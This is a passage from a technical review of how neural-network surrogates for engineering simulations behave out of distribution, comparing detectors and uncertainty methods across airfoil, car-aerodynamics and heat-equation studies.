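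In *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) replied to Balestriero and colleagues that most test samples lie inside the hull in the last hidden layer of typical networks. Bonnasse-Gahot also found that closeness to the training data predicted accuracy better than hull membership did. The researchers disagree about whether networks interpolate, but they all reject hull membership as a guide to accuracy.

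Under the hull definition, almost every prediction with many design variables is extrapolation, including the accurate ones. Calling a prediction extrapolation therefore doesn't imply that it is risky, as it does in everyday use, where "extrapolation" suggests going beyond known cases and "interpolation" suggests predicting safely between them. If a surrogate is said to "only interpolate", an engineer needs to know whether that means within the sampled ranges, within the hull or close to training runs.

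### Small errors outside the hull

With few variables, the hull test is at least informative enough to try. Wade and Teferra (2026), in *A numerical study into neural network surrogate model performance for uncertainty propagation*, tried it on a surrogate for steady heat conduction in a flat region. Uncertainty propagation means feeding many random inputs through a model to find the spread of its outputs. Four random numbers, each between −3 and 3, set the heating pattern, and the surrogate predicted the temperature field. They trained the main network to satisfy the heat equation for 400 random heating patterns, then compared its predictions with a solver's on 1,500 others.

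One study marked test cases whose four inputs lay outside the hull of the training inputs, and test cases for which the network predicted a peak temperature that exceeded every peak it predicted for the training cases. Predictions for inputs outside the hull did not necessarily have large errors. The largest errors came from cases with an unusually high predicted peak, and the worst was 15.6 times the average. Tests on two other networks led to the same conclusion.

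In one bad case, a network trained on temperatures up to 766 K predicted a peak only 5.7 K above that maximum. The true peak was 783 K, which is 17 K above it.

Checking the predicted peak is attractive because it requires no solver run, but it relies on the surrogate getting the direction right. If the network had flattened that peak completely, the prediction would have stayed below 766 K and passed the check.

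The training and test inputs in this study came from the same distribution, so strictly speaking no test case was out of distribution. The large errors came from rare combinations of inputs that 400 random samples did not include.

### A change of physical regime

Distance between inputs is a poor measure of how much the physics changes between them. As a wing tilts further into the oncoming air, its lift rises steadily until the flow separates from the surface and the wing stalls. In an invented example, the lift coefficient rises by 0.1 per degree to 1.5 at 15 degrees, then drops sharply to 0.9 and stays there. A surrogate that draws a straight line between training runs at 10 and 20 degrees predicts 0.96 at 14 degrees, where the true value is 1.4. That input is within the range and convex hull of the training inputs, and it is before stall, like the run at 10 degrees, but the surrogate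 gets it wrong because neither run shows where stall begins.

Kirsch and colleagues avoided this by limiting their wing data to angles of attack between -10 and 10 degrees. Near 15 degrees, separated flow strongly affects the lift, and some of their solver runs did not converge. The boundary is sensible, but they could choose it only because the stall angle of this wing section is well known.

Other changes of regime have boundaries that are harder to define. In a reactor, a boiling crisis begins when vapour insulates a fuel rod from the cooling water, and the heat flow at which this happens depends on several conditions. *Towards scalable surrogate models based on Neural Fields* (2025) notes that small changes in the inputs can significantly alter the position and strength of a shock on a fast aircraft. Its surrogate was accurate over most of the aircraft's surface but had notable errors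 where the pressure changed steeply.

A surrogate can remain fairly accurate on an unfamiliar shape, even where the flow regime changes abruptly. *NeuralFoil* (2025) tested a network on an airfoil, or wing section, that was missing from its training data. In a narrow range of conditions, the solver's results jump because of how the thin layer of air next to the surface separates. The largest version of the network reproduced this jump well, although it smoothed the sharp step.

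### Error beyond a margin

If the worry is bad predictions, one can define the boundary of the distribution by prediction error. Guérin and colleagues call the set of inputs on which a network is correct its "scope", and argue that researchers should judge detectors by whether they reject inputs outside it. For a surrogate, "correct" has to mean within a chosen margin, such as 2% of drag. SmOOD, a detector described in the next section, uses error-based labels of this kind.

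Their examples come from image classifiers. Doubling the brightness of a set of test images lowered one network's accuracy from 94% to 80%, and tripling it lowered accuracy to 55%. There is no obvious brightness at which the images become OOD, but we can tell whether the network classified a particular image correctly.

An error-based definition is awkward for surrogates because retraining the network can move an input across the boundary, even though the input and the old training data are unchanged. The boundary also differs between outputs. Koratikere and colleagues tested a wing with 11 of its 21 parameters outside the sampled ranges. Their networks reproduced the main features of its surface pressure but poorly predicted where its internal structure would fail. The structural predictions were already much weaker on familiar wings, with a normalised error of about 11% against 2% for pressure,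 so unfamiliarity may not be the main cause. The comparison is also visual and covers only one wing.

Defining OOD by error also makes it true by definition that surrogates are less accurate out of distribution. Testing that claim requires a definition based on the inputs.

### Uncertainty, outliers and declared operating domains

Uncertainty is a property of the surrogate's output. It can be high on familiar inputs, for example near folds in sheet metal, and feature collapse can keep it low on unfamiliar ones. Schultz and colleagues also tried a definition under which groups of predictions count as in-domain if the predicted uncertainty matches the errors, even when the errors are large. An engineer could use such predictions because the uncertainty indicates how large the errors are likely to be.

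An outlier is a member of a dataset that differs markedly from the rest. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trace this definition to 1969 and note that it does not define "markedly". A run in the training set can itself be an outlier, such as one extreme crash among 150 ordinary ones. In image classification, out of distribution often means that the input belongs to a category the network was never trained on. For example, a network trained to recognize only cats and dogs cannot classify a frog correctly. Surrogates that predict numbers have no such clear case, because a prediction for an unfamiliar shape may still be accurate.

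Engineers can also declare in advance the conditions in which a system may operate, called its "operational design domain". *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a system used during take-off, with declared limits of Mach 0 to 0.4 and altitudes from −1,300 to 15,000 feet. There is too little data from below sea level to train a network, so the network's own domain starts at 0 feet. Heavy cargo aircraft can exceed Mach 0.4 on take-off, in which case the declared limits have to be corrected.

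A declared domain comes from the intended use, so it need not match the training data. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) checked 12,212 public training images for a system that finds runways during landing. Only about 64% fell inside the operating domain they had specified. They treat three problems separately: inputs outside the declared domain, inputs inside it but unlike the training data, and familiar inputs on which the network is wrong anyway. A simple rule can catch inputs outside the declared domain if sensors measure the relevant conditions.

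Kaakai and colleagues call an input a "novelty" when it is within every declared limit only because the declaration omits a variable that matters. For example, if a supplier delivered weaker steel, the input to a crash surrogate trained with fixed material properties would be a novelty. The input would stay the same, so no range, hull or density test could detect the change.

### Accuracy near the edge of the training data

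Published comparisons mostly find larger errors near and beyond the edge of the training data, but the size of the effect varies widely. *Graph Neural Network Based Surrogate Model of Physics Simulations for Geometry Design* (2023) tested 30 unseen airfoils under three flow conditions each. The median pressure error was 8.7%, and errors ranged from 3.5% to 28%. The worse predictions were usually near the edge of the sampled flow conditions. Some airfoils were also unusual, including one that was very thick, so the flow conditions may not explain all of the largest errors.

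*Airfoil2Vec* (2026) trained networks on one standard family of airfoils and tested them on five from other families. The average error in air velocity was at most 0.84% for the mildly curved Clark Y and 2.6–2.8% for the strongly curved Selig S1223, and the error in every case was below 4.3%. But these figures average over the whole simulated region, and the errors were largest where the wake begins, just behind where the flow separates.

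*Residual-Guided Multi-Step Conditional Generation for Fast Airfoil Flow Field Prediction* (2026) takes its test cases from a design task instead of choosing unfamiliar shapes by hand. The test set contains every shape that an optimiser, run with a solver, tried while reducing an airfoil's average drag at six speeds. Many of these shapes were outside the training distribution because nothing in the task kept them close to it. A test set like this shows which unfamiliar inputs a surrogate would receive in use.

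A wider training range can often move the boundary of what counts as out of distribution. For slow, smooth flow, *Solving all laminar flows around airfoils all-at-once* (2025) compared three surrogates on the same airfoil. Two were accurate within the range of angles used to train them but had significant errors outside it. The third, trained on a wider range that covered all of these angles, was accurate throughout.

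## How detectors flag inputs a surrogate should not be trusted on

A detector computes a score for each new input and compares it with a threshold. When the score crosses the threshold, the engineer usually discards the surrogate's answer and runs the solver instead. Detectors differ mainly in what their scores measure, and every score misses some kinds of failure.

To compare scores without choosing a threshold, researchers usually report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a random OOD case scores higher than a random familiar one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If three familiar designs score 1, 2 and 4 and two OOD designs score 3 and 5, the OOD design scores higher in five of the six pairs, and the AUROC is 0.83. An AUROC means little unless you know which cases the researchers labelled OOD, because some apply the label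 to unfamiliar inputs and others to inputs where the surrogate's error is large.

### Ranges and distances

Range and hull checks need only the training inputs and take almost no computation. They catch typing errors, wrong units and sheet thicknesses outside the simulated range. They miss gaps inside the training data, and they don't measure how quickly the error grows beyond the limit. *Neural Operators for Design-Space Surrogate Modeling of Tendon-Actuated Continuum Robots* (2026) tested several surrogates on designs increasingly far outside the training range, and one still had reasonable errors on the farthest designs. A range check would have rejected those predictions along with the bad ones.

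A distance score measures how far a new input is from the training data, usually in the network's internal features. Fan, Bin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge-Constrained Shape Optimization*, check inputs to a drag surrogate against a database of 450 simulated cars of three body types. They compute the distance to the nearest known car, the average distance to the nearest five, and the highest cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two feature vectors and ignores their lengths. They set each threshold at a percentile of the scores the known cars get when each is treated in turn as new. They flag a car as out-of-distribution if it fails at least two of the three tests.

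A sedan from outside the database failed all three checks. Its nearest neighbour was 49.2 units away, compared with 35.1 for a familiar sedan. The rejection was justified, because the surrogate's drag error averaged 14.9% on variants of the new sedan, compared with 1.2% on familiar test cars. However, the test was small, as it included only one new vehicle.

The Mahalanobis distance also takes account of how the training features vary together:

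d = √[(h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)]

Here h is the new input's feature list, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the training features. Suppose two features each have a mean of 0, a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. The points (1, 1) and (1, −1) are equally far from the mean in ordinary distance, but their Mahalanobis distances are 1.0 and 4.5, because the two features rarely move in opposite directions in the training data.

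This score can miss a gap between clusters if it uses a single mean. In the earlier example of a surrogate trained on take-off and cruise, the mean lies near Mach 0.55 and 5,750 metres, where there are no training runs. A climb at Mach 0.58 and 6,000 metres would therefore get a distance close to zero. Using a separate mean for each cluster or a nearest-neighbour score fixes this. No feature distance can detect a difference that the network has discarded through feature collapse.

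### Density models

A density model learns how probable each input is under the training distribution, and the detector flags improbable ones. The model can represent several clusters and the gaps between them. But Salehi and colleagues warn that some density models assign higher likelihood to unfamiliar data than to their training data.

Even an accurate input density does not measure how hard the physics is to predict. Raonić, Mishra and Lanthaler (2025), in *Towards a Certificate of Trust*, trained a density model on the inputs of a fluid-flow surrogate and found no clear link between an input's likelihood and the surrogate's error. One family of initial flows had the highest likelihoods, yet the surrogate predicted poorly how those flows would evolve.

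### Uncertainty scores on a flow surrogate

Any of the uncertainty estimates described earlier can serve as a detector if the developer sets a threshold on it. *Comparison of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ebert, Catalan Aragall and colleagues, 2026), presented at the computational science conference ICCS, compares five of them. The surrogate in the study replaces a computationally intensive molecular simulation embedded in an ordinary flow solver. An autoencoder compresses the velocity field into a short list of numbers, and a recurrent network predicts how that list changes over time.

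The training data came from the swirling wake behind a cylinder. The three OOD sets were a distant part of the same wake, the steady flow between sliding plates (Couette flow), and random noise. The methods included evidential deep learning, in which one network outputs the parameters of a distribution over possible means and variances. The table gives the AUROC for each.

| Method | Distant wake | Couette flow | Noise |
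|---|---|---|---|
| **Autoencoder alone** | | | |
| Ensemble of six | 0.952 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Gaussian process | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Evidential | 0.615 | 0.718 | 0.783 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.610 | 0.550 | 0.649 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.485 | below 0.05 | 0.683 |
| **Full surrogate** | | | |
| Ensemble of six | 0.541 | 0.574 | 0.720 |
| Gaussian process | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Evidential | 0.988 | 0.964 | 0.999 |

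The Laplace approximation was almost always more certain about the out-of-distribution (OOD) Couette flow than about the in-distribution wake. Reversing its ranking would have made it an excellent detector, but a developer without OOD examples would have no reason to do so.

The Gaussian process's perfect scores are weak evidence, because Ebert and colleagues chose its settings by searching for those that best separated the familiar data from the OOD data. It was therefore tested partly on the data used to tune it. The ensemble collapsed in the full surrogate because all the recurrent networks had learned from the compressed output of one autoencoder, and the team then paired them with different ones. Training each pair together would probably have made the ensemble's scores more consistent. Dropout was also at a disadvantage because its rate was only 0.001.

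These AUROCs measure how well the detectors identify novel inputs, rather than inputs the surrogate predicts poorly. Couette flow is simple, and Ebert and colleagues note that a Gaussian process may flag flows that the surrogate can still predict.

### Violations of the governing equations

Unlike the other scores, the equation residual tests the prediction against physics instead of comparing it with training data. *NeuroForge* (Jabbary and Ghanavati, 2026) tested it on surrogates for the flow around airfoils. The residual identified the worst tenth of predictions with an AUROC of about 0.9. On the strongest network tested, the rank correlation between residual and error across cases was 0.61. Rejecting a tenth of the cases by residual gave about 67% of the error reduction that a perfect detector would give, and combining the residual with an ensemble's spread raised this to 91%.

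The residual was much worse at locating the error within a single flow field, where the rank correlation was only 0.22. As in the metal-rod example, it can also miss large errors, because a smooth field close to the undisturbed airflow nearly satisfies the equations but can be entirely wrong. In addition, the residual does not reach zero for the correct solution on the grid used in the study. Repeatedly applying a learned correction reduced one measure of velocity error from 3.92 to 2.29 but raised the residual from 0.11 to 0.62. The residual is therefore useful for ranking cases, but not for estimating the size of the error.

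The residual works best when a prediction is plainly unphysical. In *A Graph-Based Inspection and Intervention Tool for Assessing Mechanistic Learning in PINNs* (2026), a network modelled a damped spring accurately for one second. When it was run for another second, its predicted displacement froze at −1.19 while the true motion died away. With a spring stiffness of 400, this left an unbalanced force of 476, and the residual rose by nearly three orders of magnitude.

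Conservation checks are a coarser version of the same idea. They test, for example, whether as much air leaves a region as enters it. *Learnable composition for neural operators* (2026) recommends them because a low average field error does not guarantee conservation or accurate total loads. A prediction can also pass these checks and still be inaccurate, because errors in different places can cancel in the totals.

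### SmOOD and local sensitivity

*SmOOD* (Ben Braiek, Tfaily and colleagues, 2022) is an early detector from aircraft design, developed mainly at Polytechnique Montreal and the aircraft maker Bombardier. It is based on the observation that a solver's output usually changes smoothly with its inputs. If a tiny change to a design makes the surrogate's prediction jump, the surrogate is probably not reproducing the solver near that design.

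The surrogates were small feedforward networks with 15 inputs, including the wing's proportions, the engine thrust and the masses of aircraft parts. Each predicted one quantity: maximum take-off weight, time to climb to a set altitude, or balanced field length, which is the shortest runway that lets an aircraft either take off or stop safely if an engine fails. The team had 2,259 training points and 1,960 test points for each. SmOOD works as follows:

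1. Train the surrogate and measure its errors on validation runs.
2. Label a validation run OOD if its error is above the upper end of a 99% confidence interval for the validation error.
3. Nudge each input at random many times and record a sensitivity profile of four numbers. Two are the average and variance of the change in output, |f(x + Δx) − f(x)|. The other two are the sizes of the average and of the variance of the network's slopes near x.
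4. Train a classifier to predict the OOD label from the profile. OOD cases are rare, so the team added synthetic ones to balance the data.
5. For a new design, compute the profile and run the solver if the classifier's risk score exceeds 0.5.

| Quantity | OOD share of test points | OOD cases caught | Flags that were correct | Reduction in error | Running time with fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
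| Take-off weight | 1.2% | 91% | 72% | 47% | 2 min 38 s |
| Time to climb | 5.3% | 93% | 70% | 45% | 12 min 31 s |
| Field length | 1.1% | 73% | 76% | 12% | 1 min 54 s |

On average, SmOOD detected about 85% of the OOD cases, and the fallback cut the surrogates' root-mean-square error by about 35%. Compared with the 2 hours 58 minutes the solver needed alone, the speed-ups were about 68, 14 and 94 times, or 58 on average. The surrogates ran in milliseconds, and solver runs for flagged designs took nearly all the remaining time, so time to climb, which had the most flags, had the smallest speed-up.

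The share of OOD cases a detector catches can overstate how much error it removes. For field length, SmOOD caught 73% of the OOD cases but removed only about 23% of the squared error. The 73% is itself imprecise, because the test set had only about 22 OOD cases. For take-off weight, sending about 1.5% of the designs to the solver removed roughly 72% of the total squared error.

Ben Braiek and colleagues also trained Gaussian processes on the same data. Their predicted standard deviations were no higher on the inputs they got badly wrong than on the rest, so a threshold on them could not have separated the two. A simple rule based on neighbouring designs caught at most about 10% of the Gaussian processes' OOD cases for any of the three quantities. SmOOD did far better, though the comparison isn't exact because each surrogate had its own set of OOD cases.

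Because SmOOD defines OOD by error, its test shows little about new kinds of aircraft. SmOOD describes the OOD cases as extreme behaviour at scattered points, not as a new distribution. The method can also miss errors that vary smoothly. In the earlier drag example, the network's prediction continues in a straight line beyond 40 m/s, so its slope at 80 m/s is the same as at the edge of the training data. The sensitivity profile would look normal, even though the prediction is 800 N too low.

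Two senior Bombardier engineers who reviewed the results said that a few bad predictions can lead an automated search to settle on a design that is feasible but inefficient, and that the inefficiency may stay hidden for a long time.

The SmOOD team suggested storing the flagged designs and using them for further training. Fan and colleagues do this with their own detector. For the unfamiliar sedan, they ran the solver on 150 variants and trained the surrogate further on 120 of them, which cut the average error on 15 test variants from 14.9% to 1.8%. They also use a Mahalanobis score to check the best design from each automated search. For one flagged SUV design, the surrogate predicted a drag coefficient of 0.3389, while the solver gave 0.3486. After they ran the solver on more designs near that one and trained the surrogate further, a new search found a design with a drag coefficient of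 0.3355, as computed by the solver.

### Thresholds and base rates

Suppose an engineer sends 1,000 queries to a surrogate and 20 of them are OOD. The detector catches 85% of the OOD queries and raises a false alarm on 5% of the others.

| | Flagged | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OOD | 17 | 3 | 20 |
| Familiar | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 66 | 934 | 1,000 |

Only 17 of the 66 flagged queries, about one in four, are OOD. If just 2 of the 1,000 queries were OOD, the fraction would be about one in thirty. The AUROC would be the same in both cases, because it measures how well the detector distinguishes one OOD case from one familiar case, regardless of how common each is.

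False alarms also limit the speed-up. With 66 solver runs per 1,000 queries, the surrogate and fallback together can be at most 15 times faster than the solver alone. SmOOD's results for take-off weight imply a false-alarm rate of about 0.4%. At that rate, the detector in the example would flag 21 queries, 17 of them correctly, and the surrogate and fallback together could be up to 48 times faster.

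Developers can set the false-alarm rate using only familiar data by placing the threshold at a chosen percentile of its scores. A 95th-percentile threshold flags about 5% of familiar inputs. Raonić and colleagues instead flag any input whose likelihood is more than 1.5 standard deviations below the median of 32 training samples, which would be about 7% of familiar inputs if the scores were normally distributed. Fan and colleagues set a much stricter limit for their Mahalanobis score, at the 60th percentile. This limit would flag about 40% of designs like those in the database, but it produces few false alarms because they apply it only to the best design from each search.

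The detection rate can't be set this way. Measuring it requires OOD examples, and the result applies only to inputs like those examples. The three missed cases in the table may also matter more than all 49 false alarms, because a miss can put a wrong number into a design, while a false alarm adds one solver run.

### The argument that detectors answer the wrong question

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that the trouble with most detectors goes deeper than a poor choice of score or threshold. Their evidence comes from classifiers, almost all of them for images. The argument runs as follows:

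1. **OOD detection asks whether an input came from a different distribution.** A network trained only on familiar data never learned to answer this.
2. **The network learns only the features that help with its own task.** A network that separates cats from aeroplanes and trucks has no need to learn how cats differ from dogs. When Li and colleagues showed such a network dogs, the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance.
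3. **Feature scores therefore ask whether the features are unusual, which is a different question.** The team trained a classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, an advantage no real detector has. Even this could not fully separate the two groups on the harder image collections.
4. **Where the features do differ, nobody knows in advance which ones matter.** Keeping only the most useful directions raised the AUROC by more than ten percentage points on average, but the best directions for one OOD collection made detection worse on others.
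5. **Uncertainty scores ask which known category fits best.** A familiar photograph containing several objects can be ambiguous, and a classifier can be confident about an unfamiliar one. At thresholds that accept 95% of familiar images, uncertainty scores also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones, averaged over 14 networks.
6. **Better epistemic uncertainty does not help.** With unlimited familiar data, the network's weights would become certain and its epistemic uncertainty would vanish, although OOD inputs would still exist. In a small test with a Laplace approximation, detection got worse as the training set grew.

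Li and colleagues conclude that combining scores, enlarging the network or training it on sample outliers cannot remove the mismatch. Training on outliers even cut accuracy by more than ten percentage points on altered versions of familiar images.

Density models avoid the classifier's problem, but some researchers argue that they have another. Suppose familiar inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and OOD inputs follow one with mean 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. Using the exact density of the familiar data as the score gives an AUROC of about 0.86. Flagging the largest values instead gives 0.92, because the density score also flags very negative values, which are rare but almost never OOD. The best score depends on the OOD distribution, which the developer usually doesn't know.

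The point about features applies to surrogates almost unchanged, because it describes feature collapse. The dog poses the same problem for the cat classifier as the estate car did for the drag surrogate. The point about ambiguous categories applies less well, since a deterministic solver gives one answer per input. However, a surrogate can still output a high residual variance for familiar shapes that are hard to predict.

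The claim about unlimited data is the weakest because it assumes that the training data eventually determine every weight. In Young's linear example, an ensemble's predictions still differ in directions the data never cover, however many runs the developer adds elsewhere. The evidence also shows that these detectors are unreliable, not that they never work. Many do well when the unfamiliar data are very different from the training data, as the noise test on the flow surrogate showed.

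### Predicting error instead of novelty

An engineer could reply that novelty was never the concern and that a detector should predict error, as Guérin and colleagues argue for classifiers. SmOOD takes this approach, and Raonić and colleagues provide the most extensive evidence for it. They train a generative model on pairs of inputs and correct outputs, then score a new input x together with the surrogate's own prediction ŷ. Their heuristic argument gives approximately:

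log(error) ≤ α log ε − log p(x, ŷ)

Here ε is the average error on the training distribution, α is a constant between 0 and 1, and p is the likelihood of the pair. Errors can be large where the pair is unlikely.

The score separated large errors from small ones with an AUROC that ranged from 0.81 for outlining brain tumours to 0.999 for one kind of fluid flow. For a humidity forecaster trained on South America, the detector flagged all the cases from Africa and Asia, where the forecasts were poor. The detector did not need the correct outputs for the test cases.

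The reply therefore rebuts the claim that detectors have the wrong goal. If a surrogate predicts Couette flow well, an engineer would consider it a mistake to flag that flow, even if it is new to the surrogate. Errors are also easier to check than novelty, because anyone can run the solver.

If a network's features don't distinguish an estate car from a fastback, they are no better for predicting the error than for detecting the novelty. A separate model of inputs and outputs may detect the difference, but it was also trained on the old data. The derivation by Raonić and colleagues guarantees the bound only for most cases from the training distribution, so the support for it elsewhere is experimental. They needed about 64 cases with known answers from a new distribution to turn their score into an error estimate for it.

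An error predictor is most trustworthy where the developers have solver runs to check it against. In a new regime without solver runs, a simple novelty check is still useful because it flags inputs where nobody has measured the surrogate's error.

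## Whether uncertainty rises with error outside the training range

A surrogate's stated uncertainty can warn an engineer about an unfamiliar design only if it rises for that design, and it can serve as an error bar only if it rises about as fast as the error. Two studies seem to disagree about whether deep ensembles do this. In the study on simple equations, ensembles mostly did far better than the other existing methods. In the study on car aerodynamics, an ensemble's uncertainty did not rise as fast as its error, and neither did that of the other methods.

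### A heat equation beyond the trained range

Mouli, Maddix and colleagues (2024), in *Using Uncertainty Quantification to Characterize and Improve Out-of-Domain Learning for PDEs*, started with a problem that has a one-line solution. Heat spreads along a line according to:

∂u/∂t = k × ∂²u/∂x²

Here u is the temperature and k is the diffusivity, which sets how fast heat spreads. The temperature starts as a sine wave and stays at zero at both ends, so the exact solution is u = sin(x) × exp(−kt). The wave keeps its shape as it decays, and it decays faster when k is larger.

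The team trained a Fourier neural operator, a network that splits its input into waves of different frequencies, on 400 solutions with k between 1 and 5. They then tested it on k in the ranges 5–6, 6–7 and 7–8, and compared four existing methods for estimating uncertainty. All four worked reasonably well inside the training range. At 7–8, the ensemble's uncertainty band contained the true solution, but the other three methods gave narrow bands that missed it even at three standard deviations.

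To compare the methods numerically, the team used a score called n-MeRCI:

n-MeRCI = (average of τσ_i − average |e_i|) / (largest |e_i| − average |e_i|)

The factor τ is the 95th percentile of |e_i|/σ_i, so the scaled uncertainties τσ_i cover 95% of the errors. If σ is proportional to the error at every point, the score is 0. If σ is the same everywhere, τσ is close to the largest error and the score is close to 1. The table also gives a calibration error, the root-mean-square difference between predicted and observed probabilities.

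| Method | n-MeRCI, k = 1–5 | n-MeRCI, k = 5–6 | n-MeRCI, k = 7–8 | Calibration error, k = 1–5 | Calibration error, k = 7–8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer Laplace | 0.13 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.49 |
| Learned variance | 0.18 | 1.17 | 1.70 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.16 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.37 |

The three weaker methods failed as soon as k left the training range. For k between 7 and 8, the ensemble was only slightly more accurate than the Laplace method (mean squared errors of 0.00011 and 0.00012), so its advantage came almost entirely from where it assigned uncertainty. The ensemble's typical error there was about 25 times larger than inside the training range.

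However, the last column shows that the ensemble's calibration error nearly tripled. n-MeRCI cannot measure this increase because τ is refitted to each test set's errors. An engineer with no solver runs at k = 7–8 could not compute that τ.

The ensemble's lead also shrank on harder equations. For the Stefan problem, which has a sharp moving front, its n-MeRCI at the largest shift was 0.37, against 0.50 to 0.99 for the other three methods. For a sharp step carried along at speeds well above those in training, the ensemble scored 0.42 and the learned variance 0.38, although the second score varied a lot between training runs.

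### Why the ensemble's members disagreed

Dropout and the Laplace approximation only vary one trained solution, whereas an ensemble's members can reach different ones. Mouli and colleagues checked this by examining the ten networks. One relied mainly on low frequencies in most of its channels, while another used all the available frequencies. When k was similar to the training values, the members' internal signals differed up to the last layer, which then mapped them to nearly the same answer. The last layer had learned to do this only for inputs like the training data, so when k was unfamiliar, the internal differences led to different predictions.

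This is a correlation between diversity and good uncertainty, but the team also ran something close to a controlled test. Their cheaper method, DiverseNO, is one network with ten output heads that share every layer except the last. Its training loss is:

loss = average error of the heads − λ × average squared distance between the heads' weights

With λ = 0, training did not encourage the heads to differ, and the uncertainty estimates were much worse than the ensemble's. The gap closed as λ increased. On the heat equation at k = 7–8, DiverseNO matched the ensemble's n-MeRCI of 0.03.

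Too much diversity can harm the predictions, so the team chose the largest λ that kept the error on familiar validation cases within 10% of the best, a threshold they call arbitrary. A developer who tuned λ only for accuracy on familiar cases would set it to zero.

Misplaced uncertainty can also make predictions worse when it is used to correct them. The team corrected predictions to obey a conservation law, such as a fixed total amount of heat, with the largest changes where the stated variance was highest. On the Stefan problem, the Laplace method's variance was high where the solution was already accurate, so the correction changed the prediction there and left a real dip elsewhere untouched. With the learned variance, the correction increased the error by 1,300% in one test on flow through a porous material. DiverseNO's uncertainty was better placed, and the same kind of correction reduced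 its error by up to 34%.

### Three methods on familiar cars

In their August 2026 comparison, Tangsali and colleagues at NVIDIA moved to industrial-size problems. They tested a Gaussian-process layer, concrete dropout with 20 passes (32 for crashes) and, only on cars, an ensemble of five networks.

| Dataset | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Car aerodynamics | 3,252 Fastbacks | 100 Fastbacks, 100 Notchbacks, 100 Estatebacks |
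| Airfoils | 645 cases at angles from −2.48° to 12.45° | 196 cases up to about 2.5° beyond either end |
| Car crashes | 135 runs with varied sheet thickness | 7 held-out runs within the same ranges |

A Fastback's roof slopes down to the tail, a Notchback has a separate boot, and an Estateback has a tall, blunt rear. The networks predicted the pressure and the three components of wall shear stress at every point on the car's surface. The team fitted one scale factor per component on another 100 Fastbacks and applied these factors unchanged to all three body styles.

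| Method | Raw coverage, Fastback | Rescaled, Fastback | Rescaled, Notchback | Rescaled, Estateback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian-process layer | 90.0% | 94.9% | 92.7% | 91.1% |
| Concrete dropout | 51.1% | 94.8% | 93.3% | 92.9% |
| Ensemble of five | 68.1% | 95.4% | 94.7% | 94.7% |

The target is 95%. The Gaussian process did better on the raw figures partly because only it had an output for residual variance. The other two methods output only disagreement, which misses shared errors. For the ensemble, the raw z-RMS of 3.05 implies that this shared error was about three times the members' spread.

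Rescaling corrected the calibration of all three methods on Fastbacks. On the other body styles, the ensemble stayed close to the target, while the Gaussian process's calibration worsened most. When the team retrained the dropout and Gaussian-process surrogates from three random starts, the Gaussian process again lost more calibration on the other body styles. The team did not repeat this test for the whole ensemble.

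### The growth ratio

Coverage of 91% on an unfamiliar kind of car may look reassuring, but the Estatebacks were not very difficult. To separate the behaviour of the uncertainty from the difficulty of the test, Tangsali and colleagues defined a growth ratio:

growth ratio = (σ after shift / σ before) / (error after shift / error before)

A ratio of 1 means uncertainty and error grew by the same factor. The table gives the figures for pressure and the AUROC for distinguishing each body style from Fastbacks by average uncertainty.

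| Method | Body style | Growth in uncertainty | Growth in error | Growth ratio | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian-process layer | Notchback | 1.00 | 1.05 | 0.96 | 0.51 |
| Concrete dropout | Notchback | 0.99 | 1.05 | 0.94 | 0.45 |
| Ensemble of five | Notchback | 1.01 | 1.04 | 0.97 | 0.56 |
| Gaussian-process layer | Estateback | 1.04 | 1.24 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| Concrete dropout | Estateback | 1.03 | 1.18 | 0.87 | 0.65 |
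| Ensemble of five | Estateback | 1.11 | 1.35 | 0.82 | 0.88 |

No method distinguished Notchbacks from Fastbacks detectably better than chance, given the size of the test. This matters little here for an engineer concerned with error rather than novelty. The pressure error was only about 5% larger on Notchbacks, so sending them to the solver would have gained almost nothing.

The Estatebacks are more worrying. The ensemble detected them best and also had the lowest growth ratio. Both can be true because the AUROC depends on how much the scores of familiar cars vary. If those scores scatter by 6% around their average, an 11% rise in uncertainty is enough for an AUROC of about 0.9, even when the error has risen by 35%. A detector can therefore work well even if its uncertainty is too small to use as an error bar.

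The ensemble kept the best coverage on Estatebacks despite having the lowest growth ratio. The ratio covers only pressure, where the ensemble's relative error rose from 0.208 to 0.280. Its three shear-stress errors rose much less, and the coverage figures average over all four quantities.

Part of the lag for the Gaussian process comes from how its variance components add. The epistemic part was only about a tenth of the total standard deviation, so doubling it on Estatebacks would have raised the total by less than 2%. For pressure, it rose by only 4%, as one would expect from feature collapse.

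### Airfoils beyond the trained angles

The airfoil test shows a much larger failure. Before any rescaling, both methods were close to calibrated on angles within the training range, with a z-RMS of 1.09 for the Gaussian process and 1.18 for dropout. The team fitted scale factors on those angles and applied them to angles up to about 2.5 degrees outside the range. The z-RMS rose to 4.66 for the Gaussian process and 2.05 for dropout.

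Dropout's smaller figure is weak evidence in its favor, because its average relative error was already 0.181 on angles within the training range and rose only to 0.191 outside it. The Gaussian process was more accurate in both ranges, but its error rose more, from 0.085 to 0.150. A surrogate that fits poorly everywhere can stay calibrated under a shift because its error is already high and increases little.

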